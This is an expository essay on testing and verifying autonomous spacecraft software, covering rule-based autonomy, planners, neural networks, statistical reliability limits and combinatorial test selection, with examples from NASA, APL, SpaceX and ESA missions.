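Testers don't need to try every path. Where two branches share no data and neither affects whether the other runs, testing them separately is usually enough. Simpler code also makes testing easier. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe, of NASA's Langley Research Center, describes conservative guidelines that forbid procedures from calling themselves, forbid programs from claiming extra memory while they run, and limit anything that would make a program's behaviour unpredictable. These rules restrict what programmers can build, but Goodloe credits them with keeping assurance manageable.

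Careful coding does not help with a situation nobody thought of. In *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, Pecheur (2000) explains that engineers writing the simplest kind of onboard control have to anticipate what should happen for every possible combination of events in the spacecraft and its surroundings, and write a sequence for each. As the spacecraft becomes more complicated, the combinations multiply, and both writing and checking the code become very difficult.

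Conventional missions avoided much of this work because their software consisted mostly of separate sequences, and experts on Earth activated whichever one suited the situation. A tester could connect a test program to the command channel the experts used and run the sequences one at a time. Software that makes these choices itself needs a response to every combination that the experts would have handled as it arose.

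*APL Spacecraft Autonomy* (Cancro, 2010) traces the "if-then" rules that the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) at Johns Hopkins University used through three generations of spacecraft. ACE, launched in 1997 to study solar activity, had 64 rules, each comparing one reading with fixed values. CONTOUR, a comet probe launched in 2002, had 259, and by then a rule could also switch other rules on and off. If all 259 could be on or off independently, the number of combinations would have 78 digits.

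The Mercury orbiter MESSENGER had only 208 rules, but each used an average of 10.2 quantities, compared with 2.4 on CONTOUR. Cancro, an engineer at APL, estimates that the whole set was about 3.5 times as complex as CONTOUR's. For STEREO, a later mission to observe the Sun, testers took 12 months to check 66 requirements of the autonomy system, spending about 14 staff hours on each. Cancro concluded that the demand for more features had pushed rules to their practical limits. APL called these systems autonomous, but by Frost's test they were automation, because people had chosen every response in advance.

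### The Space Launch System

NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket built to carry the Orion capsule, has an even larger collection of fixed responses. Some of its failures spread too fast for people to react, so onboard software has to handle them. Prokop and colleagues describe the design as "monitor-respond", meaning that each algorithm looks for signs of a particular problem and triggers a set response. The rocket has more than 200 of these algorithms, which must handle more than 1,600 failure scenarios and more than 30,000 failure modes (the particular ways parts can fail).

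Engineers run every algorithm in a model that steps through the rocket's possible states and in a simulation of its physics, then test it formally in two laboratories. Even so, they can't test every combination of failures. With 30,000 failure modes, there are about 450 million possible pairs, and testing one pair a minute would take more than 850 years. Most of those pairs are presumably too unlikely to be worth testing or involve unrelated parts, but someone has to decide which pairs matter.

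Testing the code also can't show whether a particular abort algorithm should be on the rocket. An algorithm that saves the crew in one scenario might end a healthy flight in another. Prokop and colleagues report that analysts estimated both effects for each scenario and compared the number of crew losses each algorithm would prevent with the risk of a false alarm. Teams that included engineers and the crew office then judged whether each algorithm was worth having.

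Fixed branches don't guarantee that software is easy to test, but the rocket's testers do have a list of algorithms, each with a condition and a response that people wrote down.

### What testers lose with a planner

Engineers build planners partly to avoid listing the situations the software must handle. In the approach that Pecheur calls model-based, they describe the spacecraft's parts and how those parts behave, and a general reasoning program works out what to do, even in situations the engineers did not anticipate. Testers therefore have no list of situations to work from.

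A very small planner is enough to show the effect. Suppose a rover can observe three targets. The crater needs 60 watt-hours of energy and scientists value it at 10 points. The dune needs 50 and is worth 7, and the cliff needs 50 and is worth 6. The planner's only instruction is to find the most valuable set of observations that the battery can supply:

| Energy available (watt-hours) | Best plan | Points |
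|---|---|---|
| 50 to 59 | dune | 7 |
| 60 to 99 | crater | 10 |
| 100 to 109 | dune and cliff | 13 |
| 110 to 159 | crater and dune | 17 |
| 160 or more | all three | 23 |

The planner leaves the crater out when it has 100 to 109 watt-hours, and going from 99 to 100 replaces the whole plan. A tester who tried only 90 and 115 would get a plan with the crater in it both times, and might reasonably assume the same of every value in between.

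The numbers 100 and 110 do not appear in the program. It could loop through the possible sets and check whether each one fits the battery and whether it beats the best set so far. A single run with 99 watt-hours can produce both outcomes of each check, which gives full branch coverage without testing what happens at 100. With three targets, a tester can work out the limits by hand. Thirty targets would make more than a billion sets, and the limits would move whenever scientists changed the value of a target.

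Reinholtz and Patel, two JPL engineers, identified this as a central difficulty with autonomous spacecraft in *Testing autonomous systems for deep space exploration* (1998). They observed that planners and schedulers depend on optimisation, the search for the best of many options. Over most of the input space, a small change in such a program's input makes a small change in its output, so if two outputs are correct, it is reasonable to expect that the ones between them are too. That expectation is not justified in regions they called transition zones, where a small change in the input produces a radically different output.

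They also gave two reasons to expect faults in a transition zone. First, the program often operates at its limits there, and programmers make many of their mistakes at those limits. Second, the program is likely to produce unusual plans, which may push the other spacecraft programs that carry them out into conditions they weren't designed for. In the example, a rover that had photographed the crater every day for a month would suddenly have to point its camera at a cliff.

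A jump in the output can be correct. The plan for 100 watt-hours is the best one available, given the scientists' points. But the jump limits how far a tester can apply the result of one test. Boundary testing would solve this problem if testers knew where the boundaries were, as they do for the tilt rule.

### What testers lose with a neural network

A neural network's code consists largely of loops that multiply and add numbers. What the network does with an input also depends on internal numbers that were adjusted during training. If someone replaced these with random numbers, the code would stay the same and a single picture would still run every line. Statement coverage would still be 100%, but the network would be useless. NIST makes the same point about MC/DC and the other code coverage measures. They examine the logic that programmers write, but a network's behaviour comes from the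 connections it formed during training on large amounts of data.

Researchers have tried counting the neurons, the network's small calculating units, that tests activate instead of the lines of code they run. A common version requires the tests to activate every neuron at least once. Goodloe says this is not difficult to achieve and "not very meaningful either". If each of 1,000 neurons can be on or off, there are up to $2^{1,000}$ patterns of activity, a number with 302 digits. A few pictures might activate every neuron while producing only a few of those patterns.

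Testing every combination of conditions doesn't show how well image software will perform either, even when the code is conventional. Orion's camera navigation program has 8,800 lines, and Prokop and colleagues report that engineers tested every combination of conditions within its decisions, the strongest of the measures applied to the abort rule. The engineers still ran the program on thousands of synthetic pictures, because the performance requirements concerned accuracy, such as how closely it could calculate the distance to the Moon.

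Goodloe considers the lack of a precise specification a more serious obstacle than poor coverage. For most conventional software, engineers can refine a requirement into what Goodloe calls an actionable specification, which states which output should follow from which input. For a network that recognises birds, developers may have gigabytes of labelled pictures, but nobody can write down exactly what makes something a hummingbird. Testers usually keep some of the labelled pictures out of training and check the network on those. They know the correct answer for each labelled picture, but have at best a statistical argument about the rest.

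In a picture, "a rock too large to drive over" is easier to define than a bird but harder to define than a limit on a tilt reading. AutoNav's programmers could define it as a 20 cm step because their software first converted the picture into heights. A network that went straight from the picture to a steering command would not have to calculate heights, so a tester would have nowhere to look for the 20 cm limit.

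### The argument that autonomy is no harder to test

Not everyone accepts that autonomous software is a special problem. The best-known phrasing of the opposite view may be the title of a conference paper by Erann Gat of JPL. Gat (2004), in *Autonomy software verification and validation might not be as hard as it seems*, agrees that there are unsolved problems but thinks that people exaggerate them. On large state spaces, the argument runs as follows:

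1. Any program that isn't trivial has far too many states to test, whether it is autonomous or not.
2. Engineers nevertheless manage to verify traditional spacecraft software. They divide its states into a manageable number of equivalence classes, each of which contains many states in which the software behaves in qualitatively the same way.
3. Engineers can divide the states of autonomous software into classes in the same way.
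4. Therefore a large state space is not a reason to think that autonomous software needs fundamentally different methods.

The first premise is plainly true, as 32-bit addition shows. Pecheur had objected four years earlier that the range of situations is "incomparably larger" when software makes the choices, but this is a weak reply to Gat because a test that would take 585 years is as impossible to finish as one that would take a billion.

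Pecheur's other two objections concern feedback and timing. Autonomous software closes the control loop on board, so testers have more trouble steering it into the situation they want to examine. And when several parts run at once, the same inputs can produce a different order of events from one run to the next, so software that passes a test once may fail it later. Both difficulties are real, but traditional software has them too. A thermostat closes a loop, and Pecheur calls the timing problem a well-known issue in any system whose parts run concurrently.

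The second premise holds for small sets of rules but is harder to defend as they grow. APL did launch its spacecraft, but Cancro's figures show how much effort it took to check rules that affected one another. The answer depends mainly on the third premise, which is easy to accept too quickly because "equivalence class" can mean two different things.

A requirement defines classes of inputs that should be treated the same way, such as every tilt above 30 degrees. The program also divides inputs into classes, according to which ones it actually treats the same way. A single test can stand for a whole class only if the two sets of classes match. In software with fixed branches they usually do, because the programmer copied the limit from the requirement into the code, and a tester can compare the two.

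By this standard, Gat's argument works well for execution software, because the conditions that divide its inputs into classes are in the code, as they are for the abort rule. The argument also works for much of fault diagnosis. If 20 parts can each be working or broken, there are 1,048,576 combinations, but only 20 single failures and 190 pairs. A team could test all 210 if it was willing to neglect cases where three or more parts fail at once.

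This argument only half works for planners. Every plan must obey certain rules, such as never using more energy than the battery holds, and a tester can check this without knowing which plan is best, so the oracle is simple. But the energy rule puts every battery level into one class, while the small planner with three targets divides them into at least five. A pass at 90 watt-hours is therefore weak evidence that the planner will pass at 105. The tester has to look for the transition zones or find another reason to believe the planner obeys the rule everywhere. AutoNav is an easier case than most because its programmers reduced the ground to slope, roughness and step height, so a tester can choose terrain on either side of each limit.

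The argument can still hold for some learned software. Goodloe's example is ACAS Xu, a system that warns aircraft of a possible collision and tells them how to turn or climb. Engineers already knew how to build collision avoidance conventionally, so they can specify what a neural network doing the same job should do. Its inputs are also few, mainly distances, directions and speeds, and they can be grouped into classes such as "an aircraft close behind on the left". People can state the boundaries of such a class, though a tester would still have to confirm that the network responds consistently throughout it.

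The argument fails for networks that interpret pictures. Under the requirement, the king penguin photograph and its altered copy belong in the same class, but the network put them in different ones. A tester could not have told from the network's code or the pictures that a boundary lay between them. When Gat was writing in March 2004, two months after Spirit landed, spacecraft autonomy came mostly from rules, models and scoring formulas that people had written by hand. Gat's optimism was largely justified for that kind of software.

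## How much can a limited number of tests prove?

Software testers can estimate how often a program will fail in use by running it on randomly chosen cases and counting the failures, much as pollsters question a thousand or so people to estimate how millions will vote. The testers don't need to know how the program works, so they can do this even for a neural network whose code doesn't show which pictures belong in the same class.

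### How many tests a claim needs

Landing software that fails in one landing out of a hundred has a 99% chance of passing one random test, a 98% chance of passing two, and just under a 5% chance of passing 299 in a row. So if a program passes 299 random tests, either it fails in fewer than one landing out of a hundred or the testers got a result that had less than a 5% chance of happening.

The same reasoning works for any failure probability $p$ and any level of confidence $C$:

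1. Software that fails with probability $p$ passes one test with probability $1-p$.
2. If the tests are independent, it passes all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. Worse software has a smaller chance.
3. To claim with confidence $C$ that the failure probability is below $p$, the tester needs $(1-p)^n \le 1-C$.
4. Taking logarithms gives the number of failure-free tests:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

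At 95% confidence, the numerator is about $-3$, and for small $p$ the denominator is about $-p$, so $n$ is roughly $3/p$.

| Claimed failure probability | Failure-free tests at 95% confidence | Time at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 10 | 29 | half an hour |
| below 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| below 1 in a million | about 3 million | 5.7 years |
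| below 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 5,700 years |

A single failure doesn't rule out the claim, but more tests are then needed to support it. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a tester who planned to allow one failure would need about 4,740 tests, and a tester who planned to allow two would need about 6,300.

"95% confidence" means that software that isn't good enough would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the tests, not that the software has a 95% chance of being good enough.

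The huge number of possible 512 by 512 pictures does not by itself rule out statistical evidence, because the formula does not depend on the number of possible inputs. A random sample of 2,995 pictures is as informative about a camera with $10^{631,305}$ possible pictures as about one with a million, just as a poll of a thousand people works about as well in a large country as in a small one.

However, the tester learns less than an exhaustive test would show. The result sets an upper limit on how often the software fails but does not identify the inputs that make it fail. It also does not protect against an attacker, who would deliberately choose an input that causes a failure.

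### The Falcon 9 requirement

If a rocket strays towards people, a flight termination system ends its flight, for instance by destroying the rocket. Safety officers on the ground traditionally decided when to trigger the system. SpaceX's Falcon 9 carries an automated system that applies rules modelled on the officers' own, and Prokop and colleagues list its required reliability as 99.9% with 95% confidence. With $p = 0.001$ and $C = 0.95$, the formula gives 2,994.2, so demonstrating this reliability by statistics alone would take 2,995 independent trials without a failure.

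SpaceX flew the system on 13 Falcon 9 flights, far fewer than 2,995, before it first served as the primary system on 19 February 2017. On those 13 flights it ran in shadow mode, with no control over the outcome. Thirteen perfect flights would support only the claim that the failure probability is below about 21%. And if a rocket stays on course, its flight can show that the system doesn't fire by mistake, but it can't show that the system fires when needed.

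The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which US test ranges use, contains the same figure of 0.999 at 95% confidence. It describes this as a "statistically predicted reliability", and a builder meets the requirement by following the standard's rules for design, component testing and pre-flight checks. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) likewise called for a predicted figure from a statistically valid model that accounts for every subsystem.

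Such predictions suit batteries and receivers, which fail at measurable rates and can be backed up with duplicates. They are less convincing for software, because two computers running the same faulty program will make the same mistake. The standard deals with software separately, mainly by requiring an independent check.

The decision software alone could go through all 2,995 trials in simulation, which would take one computer three weeks at ten minutes per simulated launch. Random testing is therefore practical for a target of 99.9%, if the simulated launches are good substitutes for real ones.

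### Conditions that the tests must meet

The formula requires independent tests, which are harder to get than they look. A camera taking ten pictures a second collects 2,995 of them in five minutes, but they all show much the same ground in the same sunlight. Software that can't handle low sunlight would probably fail on most of them or on none, so the whole set provides little more evidence than one test.

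It is better to count each whole simulated landing as one test, with its own terrain, lighting and wind. This also accounts for the closed loop, in which the software's decisions determine what it sees next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, instead count each decision by a car's safety monitor as one test. They acknowledge that successive decisions may influence one another, so these tests are at best approximately independent.

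The software also has to stay the same. If a team finds a bug on test 2,000 and fixes it, the 1,999 earlier passes came from a different version of the program. Most of those tests would probably still pass, but a fix can introduce a new fault, so in the strict version of the calculation the count goes back to zero. The Range Commanders Council's standard therefore requires any modified software to be validated again. Rover teams change their software during a mission, as Opportunity's did when it switched the planner to a different pair of cameras, and some evidence from before each change no longer applies.

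What the tests prove also depends on how many failures the test oracle detects. If it detects only half of them, 2,995 apparent passes show that the failure probability is below 0.2%, not 0.1%. More tests won't reveal a kind of failure that the oracle cannot detect. Salako and Muhammad describe a case in which the right answer is hard to establish even afterwards. When a monitor makes a car brake and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented an accident or may have been unnecessary. The analyst has to use a model to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. The same difficulty arises when a lander abandons its descent.

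Testers should also record which kind of failure occurred. For the landings of Spirit and Opportunity, the software that estimated sideways speed had to be wrong less than 0.1% of the time, but it could fail to give an estimate up to 10% of the time. The limit on wrong estimates was stricter because a wrong estimate might wreck a landing that would otherwise have succeeded. Showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the stricter limit takes 2,995 tests with no wrong estimates, while the other limit takes 29 tests with no missing estimates. Salako and Muhammad found that combining different kinds of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the analyst tries to use the data cautiously.

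Finally, simulated tests show only how the software performs in the simulator. Suppose the software fails in fewer than 0.1% of simulated landings, but 1% of simulated landings end differently from how the real ones would. The real failure probability could then be as high as 1.1%. A billion more simulated landings might reduce the 0.1% limit almost to zero, but they would not change the 1%. To show by comparison alone that the simulator is wrong less than once in a thousand landings, a team would need to compare it with 2,995 real landings, and with that many real landings it would have little need for the simulator.

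### Landing where nobody has landed before

For a spacecraft, the most troublesome assumption is that the tests are a random sample of real operating conditions. Testers can easily draw random cases from a simulator, but someone has to decide how often it produces steep slopes, boulders or dust, and for an unvisited world that decision is largely a guess.

For example, a lander's software might always fail when the Sun is directly behind the lander, because the lander's shadow then falls on the ground it is trying to photograph. In the simulator, this happens in one landing out of 10,000. If the team runs 2,995 random landings, there is a 74% chance ($0.9999^{2,995}$) that none includes the shadow. The software would then pass every test, and the team would announce with 95% confidence that it fails less than 0.1% of the time.

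The team made no mistake in the statistics, and the 0.1% limit they announced is true for the simulated world, where the real failure probability is 0.01%. But at the actual destination and time of arrival, the shadow falls in the picture in one landing out of 20, so the failure probability is 5%, which is 50 times the limit.

A team can allow for this if it knows how wrong the simulator's proportions might be. If no condition is more than ten times as common at the destination as in the tests, the failure probability there is at most ten times the tested limit. In the example the shadow is 500 times as common, so the 0.1% limit becomes 50%, which is correct but not much use. If the simulator never draws the lander's shadow at all, no multiple is large enough. (Testers can add the shadow on purpose once they have thought of it.)

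Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testing a program in one environment did not allow anyone to predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the stress that an environment puts on software. A bridge designer can test with a heavier load than any real traffic, but software has no single equivalent of weight and may fail on an unusual combination of ordinary conditions.

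Learned software has the same difficulty on Earth. *Assured Autonomy* (Kuhn, 2021) describes a program that looked for aeroplanes in satellite pictures. After training on 21,151 pictures of Southern California, it did worse on pictures of Northern California. When it was trained on only 10,849 northern pictures, it showed no such drop on southern ones. Researchers described each picture by 12 features and checked which pairs of feature values occurred together. The southern set lacked 12% of the pairs found in the northern set, while the northern set lacked only 2% of the southern pairs. This is a single comparison, but it illustrates why a larger sample from the wrong place can be worse than a smaller one that includes the right combinations. Testing the program on a random selection of held-back southern pictures would not have revealed the drop.

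A team preparing the first landing on Europa could honestly report the probability that its software fails in its model of Europa, but would have to argue separately that the model is broad enough to include the conditions the lander might meet.

### One failure in a billion

In aviation, by contrast, the conditions are familiar, but the targets are so strict that nobody can run enough tests. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this target would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years of flying.

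Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software against a similar target. Software with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing in a ten-hour flight runs for about $10^{10}$ hours, or 1,141,550 years, on average before it fails. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for one failure to 114 years.

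Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, also examined ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment whose data they reanalysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because testing finds the faults that often cause errors first, leaving those that rarely do. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

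Another idea is to have several teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each failed on one input in a million, independently, at least two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others for every team.

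Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different method. A tester who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failing, should give it this chance of lasting another $t$ hours:

$$R = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it must already have done so for a billion. British nuclear guidance never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per use, a level that about 30,000 failure-free tests could support.

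These arguments are hard to fault for airliners. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Butler and Finelli themselves allow an exception for a system that receives only one input a day. If each test took a tenth of a second, testers could show a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour mission in about 16 months. Butler and Finelli were not optimistic about finding such a system, because slow systems usually need longer for each calculation and someone has to check the answers.

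Many spacecraft functions can be tested enough because they run only a few times. A lander lands once, and a 0.1% limit on the chance of failure may be acceptable for one function in a risky mission. Engineers can run the thousands of simulated landings needed to support that limit, even if the software makes thousands of decisions in each. For these missions, how well the simulations represent real landings matters more than how many there are.

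### Using what engineers already know

The formula ignores what engineers knew before testing began, but Bayesian statistics includes it. An assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for how reliable the software might be, and updates it with the test results.

What the tests show depends heavily on the choice of prior. Someone who considered every possible program for labeling pictures "safe" or "unsafe" equally likely would learn nothing about the next picture from 2,995 passes. No sensible engineer thinks real software is equally likely to be any of these programs, but few could honestly write down a complete prior.

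In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of someone who is 80% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The result is the least favourable answer given by any complete prior that agrees with this partial one. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) is one of the early papers that developed the method.

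Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, and wants to be 95% sure that it is at most 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, the 80% sits at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% sits just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad program is hardest to catch. The odds in favour of the software therefore start at 4 to 1, and they need to reach 19 to 1. Each passed test raises them slightly, because the good program was a little more likely to pass it. The number of tests depends on the initial belief:

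| Initial belief that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free tests to be 95% sure of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

An initial belief about the program's reliability usefully reduces the number of tests needed, but not dramatically. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the failure probability is below one in ten billion would still need about 830 million tests to support a claim of one in a billion. If the initial belief concerns the same limit as the claim, testing doesn't help, because in the worst case a good program is just below the limit and a bad one is just above it, and no practical number of tests can tell them apart.

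The initial belief also needs evidence to support it. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded all $n$ times it was used. An assessor with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or about 92% after ten successes. But "success" here means that the product met its reliability target. Ten missions that each landed once cannot show that any of their landing programs failed less than once in 10,000 landings.

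When tests may influence one another, passing more of them can lower an assessor's confidence. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that a long run of good results eventually has this effect on a conservative assessor who didn't have enough confidence before testing started. In some scenarios, a perfect record even gives the assessor less confidence than a record with a few failures, presumably because a program whose outcomes come in long runs could also have produced a perfect record.

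Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, add that the method is conservative only for a particular claim and statistical model. Wrongly assuming that the tests are independent can change the answer considerably, even if the dependence between them is slight.

The sample of tests must still be representative. In their 2026 paper on cars, Salako and Muhammad assume stable operating conditions and limit each claim to one "slice" of them. Their example is a city junction with traffic lights, on a dry day, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one version of the software. A different range of speeds would be a different slice. They also review attempts to carry confidence over after a change, for instance by arguing that a new version of the software is no worse than the old one.

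One scheme in their review, confidence bootstrapping, starts with limited use and extends it as the record of safe operation grows. A rover team could do this on a new world by starting with short drives on flat ground and gradually allowing longer ones. A lander can't build up a record this way because even its first landing must be a full one.

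## How do engineers choose which cases to test?

Random tests will probably miss a condition as rare in the simulator as the lander's shadow, but an engineer who suspects that shadows cause trouble can include one in the first test. Engineers can't calculate a failure probability from cases chosen this way, because the cases are not a random sample. The main difficulty is choosing cases that will expose problems nobody suspects yet.

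### Dividing stars into 864 classes

PLATO is a European Space Agency (ESA) telescope for finding Earth-like planets. To help it point steadily, its fine guidance software measures where known stars appear on a camera sensor, compares their positions with a catalogue and calculates which way the spacecraft is facing. Each sensor has 4,510 by 4,510 pixels, so testing every picture is hopeless. Witteck, Grießbach and Herber (2019), in *Test Input Partitioning for Automated Testing of Satellite On-board Image Processing Algorithms*, a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the University of Münster, described each test by the star in it instead of by the pixels. Four properties affect how accurately the software can locate a star's centre, and the team divided each into classes:

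- the star's distance from the middle of the camera's field (8 classes)
- its brightness (6 classes)
- where its centre falls within a single pixel, such as the middle, an edge or a corner (9 classes)
- whether its blurred image has a regular bell shape (2 classes)

That makes 8 × 6 × 9 × 2 = 864 combinations, with one test star for each. The method assumes that the software handles every star in a combination the same way. A tester could confirm this for the tilt rule by reading the code, but the PLATO team had to estimate where each class should end.

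To find out how well the tests worked, the team planted nine faults in the program, one at a time. A tenth had got in by accident. The team also generated 902 random stars for comparison, but these covered only 112 of the combinations, partly because they all fell into the same brightness class. After dropping the repeats, the team ran both sets:

| | Random stars | One star per combination |
|---|---|---|
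| Tests run | 112 | 864 |
| Running time | 1.5 hours | 11.8 hours |
| Faults found | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The 864 tests found three times as many faults as the smaller set, but there were nearly eight times as many tests, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing stars well from the benefit of running more tests. One of the three faults showed up in only one of the 864 tests. The team might have missed it if they had used a different star from the same combination.

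The tests missed the seven faults more because of the test oracle, the check that decides whether a test passes, than because of the choice of stars. A test reported a fault only if the star's calculated position was too far from its true one. Some faults moved the position too little, and others caused errors in other results, such as the estimate of the star's brightness. When Witteck and colleagues instead compared each result with that of a version they assumed to be free of faults, about 99% of the tests in either set exposed six of the planted faults. However, a team testing new software has no fault-free version to compare it with.

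### Breeding difficult sets of stars

In use, the guidance software processes many stars at once, and some sets may slow it down or cause errors even if each star is harmless by itself. A year later, the same team treated a set of 30 stars as one test case. They drew the stars from the earlier classes, leaving out those with a perfectly regular shape as unrealistic. The remaining 432 stars can form about $1.6 \times 10^{46}$ sets of 30.

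Witteck, Grießbach and Herber (2020), in *A Genetic Algorithm for Automated Test Generation for Satellite On-board Image Processing*, searched these sets with a method that imitates natural selection:

1. A program draws 20 sets of stars at random.
2. It runs the guidance software on each set and records how long the calculation takes and how inconsistent the resulting directions are. Slow, inconsistent results earn a high score.
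3. It picks sets for the next round, favouring high scores but keeping a few low ones for variety.
4. It swaps some stars between pairs of sets and occasionally replaces a star with a new one.
5. It repeats this for up to 50 rounds, or until a calculation takes longer than the 300 milliseconds that PLATO's requirements allow.

One search runs about a thousand tests. Averaged over ten searches, the method found slower and less accurate cases than the same number of random sets did. It relies on difficult sets sharing features, so that mixing two of them has a good chance of producing a more difficult one. It can easily miss a difficult set if all the sets similar to it are harmless.

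No calculation exceeded the 300-millisecond limit. But when the team searched for slowness and inaccuracy together, the scores were still rising in the 42nd round, so a longer search would probably have found worse cases.

### Covering every pair of conditions

Combinatorial testing relies on the finding that software failures often depend on only a few variables. For example, a program might fail whenever the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300, whatever the values of its other variables. A set of tests that includes every pair of variable values will trigger this failure.

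Researchers at NIST examined 15 years of medical device recalls to see how many variables each failure involved. Kuhn (2024) reports in *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?* that a single variable caused 65% of the faults, and that one or two variables accounted for 96%. Data from browsers, servers, databases and other software varied more, but no failure involved more than six variables. Software with more users or more testing tends to have fewer single-variable failures left, presumably because people have already found the easy ones. The data include only failures that somebody noticed and traced to a cause, and failures that require seven conditions to coincide are harder to notice and trace.

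A tester can cover all pairs with surprisingly few tests. Take a landing program and four conditions with three levels each. There are $3^4 = 81$ combinations, but nine tests include every pair:

| Test | Sun | Ground | Rocks | Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | flat | none | clear |
| 2 | low | gentle slope | few | thin dust |
| 3 | low | steep slope | many | thick dust |
| 4 | middle | flat | few | thick dust |
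| 5 | middle | gentle slope | many | clear |
| 6 | middle | steep slope | none | thin dust |
| 7 | high | flat | many | thin dust |
| 8 | high | gentle slope | none | thick dust |
| 9 | high | steep slope | few | clear |

For any two columns, each of the nine pairs of levels appears in exactly one test. But the nine tests cover only a third of the possible combinations of three levels, so they can miss a fault that needs three conditions. For example, a low Sun on steep ground casts long shadows, and in clear air they are sharp enough that the program might mistake them for holes. The only test with a low Sun and a steep slope has thick dust, so the program would pass all nine tests despite the fault.

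For the lander view with twelve quantities at ten levels each, there are $10^{12}$ combinations. Any two quantities have 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of levels, and one test covers only one of those pairs, so covering all pairs takes at least 100 tests. The true minimum is a little higher, but 121 tests are certainly enough:

1. Give each quantity eleven levels, numbered 0 to 10, instead of ten.
2. Write one test for every choice of two numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 10, which makes 11 × 11 = 121 tests.
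3. In each test, set one quantity to $b$ and the other eleven to the remainders when $a$, $a+b$, $a+2b$ and so on up to $a+10b$ are divided by 11.
4. Because 11 is a prime number, the levels of any two quantities determine $a$ and $b$. Each pair of levels therefore occurs in exactly one test.
5. Replace the unwanted eleventh level with any of the other ten. All the pairs that matter are still there.

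The same reasoning gives a lower limit for larger groups of quantities, and the limit rises quickly:

| Combinations covered | Tests needed, at least | Time for that many at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| every two quantities | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| every three | 1,000 | 17 hours |
| every six | 1 million | 1.9 years |
| all twelve | $10^{12}$ | 1.9 million years |

An input with many possible values can require many tests, even when engineers only cover combinations of a few inputs at a time. SBA Research (2022), an Austrian institute, studied a function in NASA's core Flight System, software that the agency reuses on many missions. The function has six inputs, with 272, 18, 4, 3, 3 and 2 possible values, which make 352,512 combinations. Covering every combination of values for any three inputs took 19,596 tests. The three inputs with the most values account for nearly all of those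 tests, because they alone have 272 × 18 × 4 = 19,584 combinations.

### How much do ordinary tests cover?

Testers can also use combinations to measure tests that they already have. NIST originally developed its measuring method for the tests of a spacecraft's software, which had 82 variables, most of them with only two values. As Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, engineers had written 7,489 tests of normal operation, faults and performance, relying on careful analysis and judgement without trying to cover combinations. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) gives the share they covered. The other columns follow from the number of values that each variable can take:

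| Variables taken together | Possible combinations of values | Share covered | Number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14,761 | 94.0% | about 890 |
| 3 | 828,135 | 83.1% | about 140,000 |
| 4 | 34.4 million | 66.8% | about 11.4 million |
| 5 | 1.12 billion | 53.6% | about 520 million |

This is a good result for tests that weren't designed to cover combinations. In NIST's other examples, the tests of a train control system covered 83% of pairs but only 32% of groups of four, and some tests of data analysis software covered just 12% of pairs. Some combinations the spacecraft tests missed may be impossible in flight, such as a valve that is open and closed at once. An engineer still has to check the missing pairs to find out which ones matter.

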